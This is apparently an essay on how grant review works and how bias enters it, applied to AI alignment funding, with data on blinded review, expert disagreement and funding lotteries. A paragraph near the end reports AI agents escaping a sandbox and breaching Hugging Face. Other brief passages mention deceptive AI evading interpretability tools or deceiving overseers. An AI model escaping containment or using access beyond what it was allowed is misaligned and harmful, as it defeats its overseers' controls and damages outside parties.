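Many people's first suggestion is to hide applicants' names, and Nakamura's team tested it for the NIH. They took 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar original scores and circumstances, and another 400 from white scientists at random. Three new reviewers read each application as written, and three others read a version without names and institutions. These were the average scores, where 1 is best and 9 is worst:

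| Applicants | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White scientists, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White scientists, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Hiding names cut the racial gap by about half, but only because white scientists' scores got worse. The main test, specified in advance, was not significant (P = 0.17), but a secondary test using the random sample was.

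White applicants may have lost the benefit of a famous name or institution, in which case hiding names makes review fairer. Alternatively, the proposals may have made less sense without the names, since a leading expert in a technique might not bother to explain it. In that case, applicants would soon learn to write for anonymous review, and white applicants would regain their advantage.

Anonymity was also incomplete. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of cases, and would probably do so more often in a field as small as alignment. Removing the names took staff 4 to 12 hours per application, including checks. At that rate, 10,000 proposals would take 40,000 to 120,000 hours, while giving each proposal three two-hour reviews would take 60,000. Asking applicants to leave out their names would take the funder almost no staff time.

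People interviewed for *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, a French study, suggested hiding names more often than any other change. One reviewer objected that a team can write a good proposal without the means to carry it out. A funder could address this by having reviewers score the anonymous project first, then check whether the team can do the work. Nakamura and colleagues call such two-stage designs interesting but did not test one.

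**Structured criteria** do little by themselves. NIH reviewers already give separate scores for significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. In another paper, from 2020, Erosheva and colleagues found that these scores completely account for the racial gap in overall scores, so the gap is already present in the criterion scores. The Canadian results suggest that the choice and weighting of criteria matter more.

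There is little evidence for **mixed panels**. In Forscher's experiment, white male reviewers responded to the invented names in the same way as other reviewers did, so changing who sits on a panel might not have altered the scores. About 2.4% of the reviewers in Hoppe's data were Black, close to the Black share of applicants, but they were too few to show what a more varied panel would do.

Mixing reviewers from different fields may have more effect. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 experiments in working peer-review systems and concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know, and that most attempts to change reviewers' behaviour have little effect on their judgements. But a funder that excludes everyone with a stake in a topic also loses the people who know it best, and Li's results suggest that this could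 make its decisions worse.

Funders could also correct scores afterwards. Bergman and Jönsson (2025) consider this remedy for the Swedish Research Council in *Post Hoc Intervention as a Remedy for Gender Bias*. It is hard to know how much to correct, because experts can disagree about whether reviewers caused a gap, as they did over the Swedish fellowships and the NIH's topics.

### What a hurried funder would favour

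A funder with ten times the money and the same staff will want quick ways to sort applicants. No study has tested how this would change bias in alignment grants, so what follows is inference from other fields.

Relying more on **track record** would probably widen gender gaps, as the Canadian programme that focused on applicants seems to have done. It would also make things harder for newcomers, whom the field needs if it is to spend much more money well. And it could make the effects of early luck permanent, because some applicants win awards largely by chance and the next evaluator may treat those awards as proof of ability.

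Track record is informative, so ignoring it would be a mistake, although Li and Agha's results suggest that NIH reviewers learned more from the proposals. A funder short of time could use track record only to check that teams are competent, then rank the competent teams by their plans.

**Referrals** would favour people whom the evaluators or their friends already know. An extreme example comes from Kazakhstan, where anonymous experts scored 4,488 applications before panels of local science managers chose the winners. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) found that an applicant's organisational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most, while the experts' scores explained little. Alignment funders work in a very different setting, but many of them also know their applicants personally. Someone who has worked with an applicant can still tell a funder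 things that would not appear on a form, but relying on referrals puts good applicants at a disadvantage if nobody in the network has met them.

If reviewers favour **known institutions**, this would strengthen the apparent advantage in Nakamura's data. In alignment, the known institutions include a few companies and nonprofits as well as universities, so a capable researcher at an ordinary university could lose out to a weaker one with a better-known employer.

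Speed may also make bias worse directly. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*, William Cox, one of Forscher's co-authors, says that bias is less likely when people have plenty of information, take time to think and have to answer for their decisions. Reviewers in their experiment wrote detailed critiques of three proposals each, so the finding of no race or gender bias may not apply to someone skimming fifty forms in an afternoon.

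Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the field's money in 2025, so a preference its grantmakers share can decide whether a whole approach gets funded. If the field had twenty equal funders and one disliked a line of research, applicants could go to the other nineteen.

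## What makes alignment proposals harder to judge?

Alignment funders have no agreed measure of progress, and experts disagree about which lines of research can work. Some results could make AI systems more capable as well as safer. The people best placed to judge a proposal often know the applicants, and some depend on the same funders or companies. Funders have published a little about how their past grants turned out, but too little to show how well they choose.

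### What carries over from other fields

The arithmetic of reliability, shared bias and range restriction is the same for alignment as for medicine. The evidence on panels probably applies to alignment too, since reviewers who discuss proposals together can persuade one another in either field.

Specific numbers from other fields are riskier to apply to alignment. The single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 comes from fields where reviewers tend to have similar training and a common idea of a good result. Alignment evaluators have less common ground, which could lower their reliability. But open calls may attract many plainly off-topic proposals, which are easier to agree on. The findings on validity are the hardest to transfer, because nearly all of them rely on citations, and alignment researchers release much of their work as blog posts or software. Machine learning conferences are the closest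 in subject, but their reviewers judge finished papers rather than proposals.

### What counts as progress

A malaria charity can count cases and learn which of its grants reduced them. Writing about policy grants, a critic who ran an AI policy group argues that AI safety funders can't learn this way, because the catastrophe they want to prevent either happens or doesn't. Technical research gives more feedback, since a team can plant a flaw in a model and check whether its method finds it. But researchers can still only guess whether the method would work on a far more capable system.

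The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for AI safety and related causes, gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outsider's review, found that average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But the reviewer added that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure. An evaluator who cares about research output and one who cares about public understanding could look at the same view counts and disagree about whether the grant worked.

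People also mean different things by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims: that AI systems reliably do the tasks people give them, that they don't worsen social problems, and that they don't pursue harmful goals of their own. A video recommendation system may keep people watching, as its developer intended, and still make them more polarised. Evaluators with different aims in mind would score a plan to improve it very differently.

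Jha and colleagues recommend separate reviewer pools for the different kinds of alignment work. Reviewers within each pool would probably agree more. The funder would still have to divide its money between the pools, and that division can matter a lot, as the very different success rates across the NIH's institutes show.

### Experts disagree about what can work

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of these disagreements, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research directions. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated only the directions they knew. They scored each of these from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on tractability, meaning whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

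The table shows some of the directions on which they agreed most and least. The standard deviations, in brackets, are the square roots of the survey's variances.

| Direction | Raters | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 4.4 (0.6) | 4.3 (0.4) |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.7 (0.7) | 4.2 (0.7) |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.4 (0.7) | 4.0 (0.6) |
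| Foundations of interpretability | 7–8 | 3.4 (1.6) | 3.4 (1.1) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.4 (1.7) | 3.2 (1.5) |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.9 (1.6) | 3.3 (1.7) |

The experts disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Their ratings were more spread out than if they had picked whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random, which would give a standard deviation of about 1.4. Yet they largely agreed that testing and applying interpretability methods was worthwhile. They seem to agree that understanding a model's internals would be useful, but disagree about whether analyzing the model piece by piece will produce that understanding.

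Part of the contrast comes from the survey's design. Ratings that average 4.7 out of 5 have little room to vary, and with so few raters per direction, chance will put some directions at the top of any list of disagreements. The small number of raters also makes the overall ranking unreliable. The top-ranked direction, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three people. The survey also rated research directions rather than individual proposals, and an evaluator who doubts circuit analysis may still be able to tell a careful proposal for it from a careless one.

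A narrower poll found a similar split. In 2026, CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, asked 14 researchers whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Answers on a scale from −5 to +5 averaged +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The panel leaned toward people who work on animal welfare and the risk of extreme suffering, so it doesn't represent the field. A funder choosing among interpretability proposals still needs some answer to the question.

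Disagreement extends to the largest grants. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed 59 attendees. They were still debating whether automating alignment research with AI is a real strategy or merely a hope. Coefficient's grant to Resolution rests partly on that idea. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook. If so, the wider field is probably even more divided.

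Adding evaluators doesn't settle this kind of dispute, but it does change which projects win. Suppose half of all evaluators would give a proposal 5 points and the other half 1, and the funder supports anything that averages at least 3.5. With one evaluator, the proposal wins half the time. With ten, it needs seven supporters and wins about one time in six. The larger panel is more reliable, but it usually turns down research directions that split the field, even though one of them may turn out to be right. A funder that wants to support some of them has to set money aside for them or let individual grantmakers choose.

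Reviewers recruited from outside the field may not know the concepts behind alignment proposals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Such reviewers could check whether an experiment is sound, but many would need a briefing before they could explain why it matters.

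### Results that also speed up AI

Suppose a project teaches language models to make fewer false statements. An evaluator worried about misinformation will welcome it, but one worried about losing control of AI may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues use this example to argue that progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. They list how often this happens as a question for future experiments. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may help on every view of alignment with little downside.

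One respondent to O'Brien's survey had the same worry about the top-ranked direction, that learning to forecast new abilities might also help developers build them.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about a 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the funder expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Critics say the grant gave money and credibility to an organisation that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. In the grant's defence, OpenAI would probably have grown quickly anyway, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and the board seat offered some influence over how it grew.

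OpenAI's research in those years doesn't settle the argument. Its safety researchers helped develop a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method made models better at following instructions and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Some alignment researchers count it as progress, and others think it mainly sped up the industry.

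For most medical grants, a funder can assume that success would be good and ask how likely it is. An alignment evaluator may reject a project because it is very likely to succeed and success would also advance AI capabilities. If evaluators give only a single score, the funder can't distinguish this objection from doubts about the team. None of the five criteria UK AISI listed for the Alignment Project's first stage covered side effects on capabilities. Scoring these separately would take little time and would show which disagreements are about the work itself and which are about whether anyone should do it.

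### What past grants show

The outsider's review of 23 LTFF grants from 2018 and 2019, worth about $804,000 in total, rated 11 as having met or beaten expectations and 6 as having fallen short. There was too little information to judge the other 6. The share that did at least as well as expected is therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those 6 turned out. The 11 successes received 41% of the money.

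One person made these judgements, mostly from quick searches of public information. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find. The sample covered a small part of the fund's history, and not all of it was alignment research. According to EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and closed it in 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. A manager of the fund once said it should publish more evaluations of its grants, but that it had commissioned some and been unhappy with the results.

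Even a precise success rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how the rejected projects would have done with funding. If 60% of the funded projects met expectations and 60% of the rejected ones would have too, the fund did no better than picking at random.

Open Philanthropy instead checked its grantmakers' forecasts. When recommending a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 forecasts that grantmakers had later marked true or false, covering all of the funder's causes.

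The measure was the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The grantmakers averaged 0.217, which is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The grantmakers' probabilities were mostly about right on average. For example, roughly 60% of the events they called 60% likely happened. They did less well at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. Prieto puts this ability, known as resolution, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes. Grantmakers typically spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast and could perhaps do better with more time. They seemed badly overconfident when they were more than 90%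 sure, since little more than half of those events happened, but there were only eight such forecasts.

These results are some evidence that grantmakers can predict what their grantees will do next, but weaker evidence that the grants were worth making. Many forecasts concerned hiring or other milestones, which a team can reach even if its research produces nothing useful. Others concerned the funder's own opinion, such as whether it would want to renew the grant. The person who made a forecast usually scored it as well, and another 602 forecasts had come due but had not been marked true or false. Because the forecasts covered only grants that the funder approved, they also can't show whether grantmakers distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

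### Why success stories aren't a success rate

Funders often point to their best grants. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some students associated with Stanford. The project became MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff at the time. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

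If those figures are even roughly right, $250,000 was a small price. But a list of successes leaves out how many similar grants achieved little. If one applicant in a hundred goes on to do something remarkable, a fund that picked 820 winners at random would expect about eight success stories, which could look impressive in an annual report. A skilled funder would pick more successes than random selection would. To measure that skill, the funder needs the results of all its grants and some idea of how the applicants it rejected would have done.

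The LTFF's successor expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and counts on an occasional very large success to make up for the rest. That can be a sensible strategy, but it makes the fund's record hard to judge. If one grant in a hundred produces most of the value, it may take years to tell a skilled fund from an unlucky one.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that many of its most important grantees didn't look that way at first. This is a good argument for making small, speculative grants, but it also suggests that an evaluator comparing early proposals would have had little evidence to judge them by. A former Coefficient grantmaker says that some of the successes are also confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

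### A small field that funds itself

Even the outsider who reviewed the LTFF's grants left out 5 of 28 (18%) because of possible conflicts of interest.

Funders have closer ties to the people they fund. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its announcement. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. The more recent grant to Resolution went to a team that included people who had run the Alignment Project. These ties don't show that either decision was wrong, and people who had worked together may have known things a stranger would have missed. In a field this small, excluding everyone with a connection could also leave nobody who understands the proposal.

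Anthropic's flotation raises a different concern, about what grantees will feel free to say. The argument is that when Anthropic's founders and staff give away shares, much of the money goes to AI safety groups, including some that test Anthropic's models or propose rules for the company. Even if nobody tells these groups to be kind, donors will tend to support work that fits their own view of AI safety, groups will notice what gets funded, and those that want Anthropic to slow down will grow more slowly. A research institute that depends on a drug company has the same problem even if its staff are honest and the drug works, because it would risk its funding if it ever reported that the drug didn't work.

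One version of the argument includes two predictions for the next five years: Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups calling for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The first would be easy to check. The second is a weaker test of the argument, since these groups might also grow slowly because their work was worse or their donors had other priorities.

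There are also opposing pressures. Anthropic's staff have varied opinions, and some may pay for criticism of their employer. Governments and older foundations also fund AI safety. There is no record to examine yet, because most of the shareholders can't sell their shares until next year.

Anthropic will control part of the money itself. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to nonprofits. The board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half, so nonprofits that hope for grants have a reason to want the company to grow. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which keeps it from buying political influence through the fund but also prevents the fund from paying for campaigns for stricter AI laws.

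An incident at OpenAI shows how funding and scrutiny already overlap. In July 2026, the company's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, Redwood Research and the model evaluator METR, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025.

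That grant gave Redwood no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI, since Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook shares. If anything, it meant Redwood didn't need OpenAI's money to survive. But Redwood could only get access with OpenAI's permission, and an investigator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. TNW worries mainly about the next wave of money, which will come from shares in the companies that grantees examine. If those shares fell sharply, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink too, possibly when it was most needed.

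Berger defended the arrangement in a Semafor interview that TNW quotes, saying of Coefficient, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than governments can, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also pointed out that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff.

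This is a good case for letting philanthropists pay for scrutiny while governments catch up, but it leaves open who should pay for scrutiny of Anthropic once Anthropic shares supply much of the money. The OpenAI Foundation could do it, and Anthropic's donors could pay for scrutiny of OpenAI, but strict regulation might reduce the value of the shares both groups hold. Multi-year grants would help, because a group with three years of funding already secured can risk upsetting a donor.

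### The missing study

None of these surveys and reviews had several evaluators independently score the same alignment proposals. O'Brien's experts rated research directions rather than proposals, the LTFF's reviewer worked alone, and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers checked their own forecasts. Alignment has no well-known equivalent of the large sets of reviews from Norway and the NIH. UK AISI may have similar data for the Alignment Project's shortlisted proposals, but it didn't include scores in its announcement.

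A useful study need not be very large. If the true reliability of a single reviewer is 0.3, having five evaluators review each of 100 proposals would put the estimate between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. At two hours per review, that would take about 1,000 hours, or half a person-year. Testing how reliably grantmakers investigate proposals would take more work. If two grantmakers separately investigated each of 30 proposals, the estimate could fall anywhere from zero to about 0.6, a range too wide to be of much use to the funder.

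The proposals should be a random sample of all applications, including rejected ones, to avoid the range restriction that has confused the NIH debate. Evaluators should score them before any discussion, with separate marks for the research direction, the plan, the team and the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. They should also state their ties to the applicants and which research directions they think can work. The funder could then see whether two evaluators disagreed about a particular plan or about interpretability in general.

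To test validity as well, other experts would have to judge the results some years later without knowing the original scores. They would need to look at both the funded projects and the rejected ones that went ahead with other money.

Publishing grant assessments would raise privacy problems. The LTFF's reviewer kept most individual assessments private, fearing that a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. A funder could publish the scores without names or proposal texts, but in a field this small, a topic and a budget may be enough to identify the applicant. The funder would probably have to ask for consent on the application form and give the full data only to researchers who agreed to keep it confidential.

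## What do funding lotteries gain and lose?

A lottery relieves reviewers of the closest decisions and keeps their biases out of them. Reviewers still have to screen proposals, and a lottery may attract more of them. The loss in quality depends mostly on how wide a range of proposals enters the draw. Drawing among a few proposals at the funding line loses very little, but drawing among everything above a low bar ignores much of what the reviewers learned. Trials in other fields show who applies and who wins, but they are too small to show whether the research gets better or worse.

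### The case for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder awards some or all of the grants at random among those that pass. Fang and Casadevall proposed one for the NIH in *Research Funding* (2016). Both had worked on the reanalysis in which NIH scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations.

"Research Funding: The Case for a Modified Lottery" argues that reviewers can reject proposals that are infeasible or badly conceived, but can't rank the good ones. This mattered little when the NIH funded more than half of its applications. At funding rates near 10%, a single hostile reviewer can block an application, and a few people can steer a field. The paper therefore describes the current system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

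Under their plan, reviewers would decide only whether each application has merit, and a computer would draw the winners from those that do. If the NIH could fund 10% of applications, the pool would hold the top 20% to 30%. Applicants who lost the draw could enter the next one four months later without rewriting anything, but nobody could enter more than one application at a time. Panels would stop meeting to argue over rankings and would write critiques only for the applications they rejected. The public could also see from the odds in the draw how much good research goes unfunded.

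The premise is stronger than the evidence supports. NIH scores predicted citations a little, most clearly among the best-scored grants, and average scores beat a lottery in Wang's study of rejected papers. The reliability model gives a rough estimate of what would be lost by using a lottery. The table assumes three reviewers per proposal, a single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 and money for 10% of proposals. The last column also assumes, as before, that reviewers' collective opinion correlates at 0.5 with what projects later achieve.

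| How the funder fills its awards | Share to the best 10%, by reviewers' collective opinion | Share to the best 10%, by later results |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 51% | 25% |
| Draw from the top 20% | 37% | 21% |
| Draw from the top 30% | 29% | 18% |
| Draw from everyone | 10% | 10% |

Drawing grants at random from the top 30% of applications loses more than two fifths of the right picks if they are judged by the reviewers' own standard, but only about a quarter if they are judged by later results. A draw loses fewer of the right picks when reviewers are worse at predicting those results.

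Lotteries also remove less bias than Fang and Casadevall suggest. They write that every woman or minority applicant with a meritorious application would have an equal chance, but reviewers would still decide which applications are meritorious. Under plain ranking, the half-point penalty cut a group's chance of an award from 10% to 4.5%. With a draw from the top 30%, the penalty would still cut that chance to about 5.8%, so most of the harm would remain. At the NIH, much of the racial gap arose when panels chose which applications to discuss, and a draw at the end would not have changed that.

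### Drawing from everything above a bar

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has run a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay a fixed NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for unconventional health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants send six pages without their names.
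2. Three panel members each say yes or no to whether the idea is viable and could transform its field.
3. Proposals with at least two yeses enter the pool.
4. Staff give each proposal in the pool a random number in a spreadsheet, then fund from the smallest number up until the money runs out.

The panel makes most of the decisions. It rejected 308 of the 394 applications between 2013 and 2019. Of the 86 that entered the pool, 56 were funded, so the draw accounted for only 30 of the 338 rejections. In 2016 and 2018, the budget covered every proposal that passed.

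### Drawing only around the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main research funder, draws only among proposals that it can't confidently place above or below the line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a method for finding them:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).
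2. A statistical model splits each score into the proposal's quality, the reviewer's usual strictness and random error. It gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal.
3. The funder works out each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the probability that each competitor is better. If one rival is 90% likely to be better and another 20%, with no others in the running, the expected rank is 2.1.
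4. If there is money for seven proposals, the seventh-best expected rank becomes the provisional funding line.
5. Each proposal also gets an interval with a 50% chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose whole interval is better than the line win, and those whose whole interval is worse lose. The rest enter the draw.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a "political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. A more usual 95% interval would be far wider and would put many more proposals into the draw. They applied the method to fellowship applications from February 2020 and found that three of the five panels needed no draw. The other two would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided four of the 32 awards.

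In a simulation, the model's rankings of proposals also had about 14% less squared error than rankings based on plain averages. This improvement comes from adjusting for strict and generous reviewers, so a funder could get it without a lottery.

### When a weaker proposal beats a stronger one

Suppose five proposals compete for two awards. The first lottery draws from all proposals whose scores average at least 3.5. The second uses the Swiss rule, except that each proposal's interval runs from its lowest score to its highest.

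| Proposal | Scores | Average | Chance with a draw above 3.5 | Chance with a draw around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 50% | 0% |
| E | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | 0% | 0% |

If the draw includes everything above 3.5, D wins and A loses one time in three, even though A's lowest score is higher than D's highest. The Swiss rule avoids this by setting a line at the second-best average, 4.67. A wins outright because all its scores are above the line, and D loses because all its scores are below it. B and C have scores on both sides, so they enter a draw for the second award. The winners' average score is 5.17 under plain ranking, 5.08 under the Swiss rule's narrow draw and 4.58 under the wide draw above 3.5.

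Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) object to the wide draw for this reason in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. Ten of the New Zealand applicants whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had a similar worry about extending lotteries to other grants. These applicants wanted the funder to support standout applications directly and draw lots only for the rest.

Goldberg and colleagues also object to the Swiss method. They prove that a funder that fully trusts its statistical model never needs a lottery to get the best expected result. If the model gives B a slightly higher expected quality than C, picking B is at least as good on average as tossing a coin.

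A draw makes more sense if the funder doesn't trust its model that far. If it knows only that B and C have overlapping ranges, always picking B will be wrong whenever C is better, while a coin toss will be right half the time whichever is better. Goldberg and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole competitions with a method called MERIT. It sets each proposal's odds of funding so as to fund as many of the best proposals as possible under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow, and it never funds a proposal over a clearly better one. In tests based on Swiss grant and machine learning conference reviews, MERIT did about as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case. It can therefore limit the harm from a bad model, but it probably won't find better research in an ordinary year.

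### Odds that follow the scores

In both example lotteries, a small change in one score can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. If one reviewer raised a score for D from 4 to 5, D's range would reach the line, and its chance under the Swiss rule would rise from zero to one in three. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found the same problem in reviews from the SNSF and two machine learning conferences, where changing one review by one point could move a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

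They propose making the chance of funding rise linearly with the average score, so that proposals above one score are always funded and those below another are always rejected. The funder chooses how steep the line is, then shifts it up or down until the chances add up to the number of awards. With a slope of 50 percentage points per point of score, A would still be certain to win. B would have a 56% chance, C 39%, D 6% and E none. The extra point for D would now raise its chance only to 17%.

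A very steep line is almost the same as plain ranking, and a flat one is a pure lottery. Of the four designs, this one seems best at keeping what reviewers learned while softening the cutoff, but its designers have tested it only on past reviews. It also treats a one-point difference in scores as meaningful, which a funder may doubt if its reviewers use the scale differently.

### Drawing before anyone reviews

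Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education holds a lottery before peer review in its Freiraum programme, which pays up to €400,000 for new approaches to university teaching. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Applicants sent a form of up to 1,500 characters (roughly 200 words). The foundation removed ineligible and near-identical forms, then drew 500 of the remaining 5,792 without judging the ideas. The winners had seven weeks to write a full proposal, and 461 did so. Two academics and a student reviewed each proposal, and 152 received grants.

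This fixes the amount of reviewing in advance, however many people apply, but nobody evaluates the other 91% of ideas. In the reliability model, funding 152 of 461 randomly drawn proposals after three reviews each gives projects that average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Reviewing all 5,792 as thoroughly would raise this to 1.7, but would take more than 17,000 reviews instead of about 1,400. The funder could also spread the time for those 1,400 reviews over all the proposals. The average would then be 0.7 if a skim is informative only in proportion to the time it takes, and 1.3 if it is as good as a full review. Drawing first is therefore better than skimming only when a skim reveals very little.

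Luebber and colleagues report about 10% more submissions and 23% more funded projects from women, but these figures are relative increases in women's share. Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, before the lottery, and about 45% in the two years after it. Their share of the winners rose from 38% to about 47%. The number of women who won fell from about 89 in 2022 to 72 in 2024 because the foundation made fewer awards.

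The change is also hard to attribute to the draw. In 2022 the foundation had accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive, which may have favoured people who were free to write at short notice. It also used one academic reviewer per proposal that year instead of two. The statistical tests were one-sided, checking only for an increase, and the change among winners would not be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test.

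Luebber and colleagues estimate that the lottery's total cost in working time is €4.2 million, 68% less than the €13.1 million for a conventional competition. But the higher figure comes from a simulation in which applicants write full proposals straight away. A funder could avoid much of that writing without a lottery by reviewing short forms first.

The short forms also took a lot of time. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on each, or around 65,000 hours on all 6,033. The full proposals took only about half as many hours in total. If the form only serves to enter applicants in a lottery, a funder could ask for much less.

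### More tickets, more screening

In 2022, the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Fellows of the academy check each application against a quality threshold, and the academy draws the winners from the roughly 60% that pass.

British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports these shares before and after the change:

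| Applicants' background | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Awards became more diverse, almost entirely because the applicants did. Asian applicants' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. Because the draw is random, the gap that remains must come from the quality threshold or from chance.

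Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round after it switched to partial randomisation. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and estimated that the switch added about 500 applicants a year. The comparison helps rule out a general rise in applications, but it can't separate the effect of the lottery itself from that of the publicity around it or a belief that the grants had become easier to win.

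The British Academy's awards may have become harder to win. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. With 600 applicants, the same number of awards would have meant a success rate of about 40%. The fellows also have twice as many applications to read, so the lottery has increased their total work unless a pass-or-fail decision takes less than half as long as scoring.

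A lottery doesn't always attract many applicants. New Zealand's Explorer Grants received 116 applications in 2013, 24 the next year and 77 in 2019. But applicants still had to get past a panel before the draw, and they saved little time. Of the 126 who answered Liu and colleagues' survey, 75% said the possibility of a draw made no difference to how long they spent on the application. The median time was ten days.

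Of the applicants surveyed, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not, but only 40% would accept one for other kinds of grant. Among those who knew their results, 78% of winners approved of the Explorer lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Only 39% of the people invited took part, and winners were more likely to reply, so the survey probably overstates support.

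Partial lotteries most clearly reduce discussion at the funding line, where panel members can leave close calls to chance instead of debating them. The UK Metascience Unit, the government's research-on-research team, has tested them in simulations and trials. Its report *A year in metascience* (2025) concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

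### Two groups at the Volkswagen Foundation

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large German research funder, came closest to testing a jury against a lottery. Its programme "Experiment!" paid up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. From 2017 it doubled the number of awards and allocated half of them at random.

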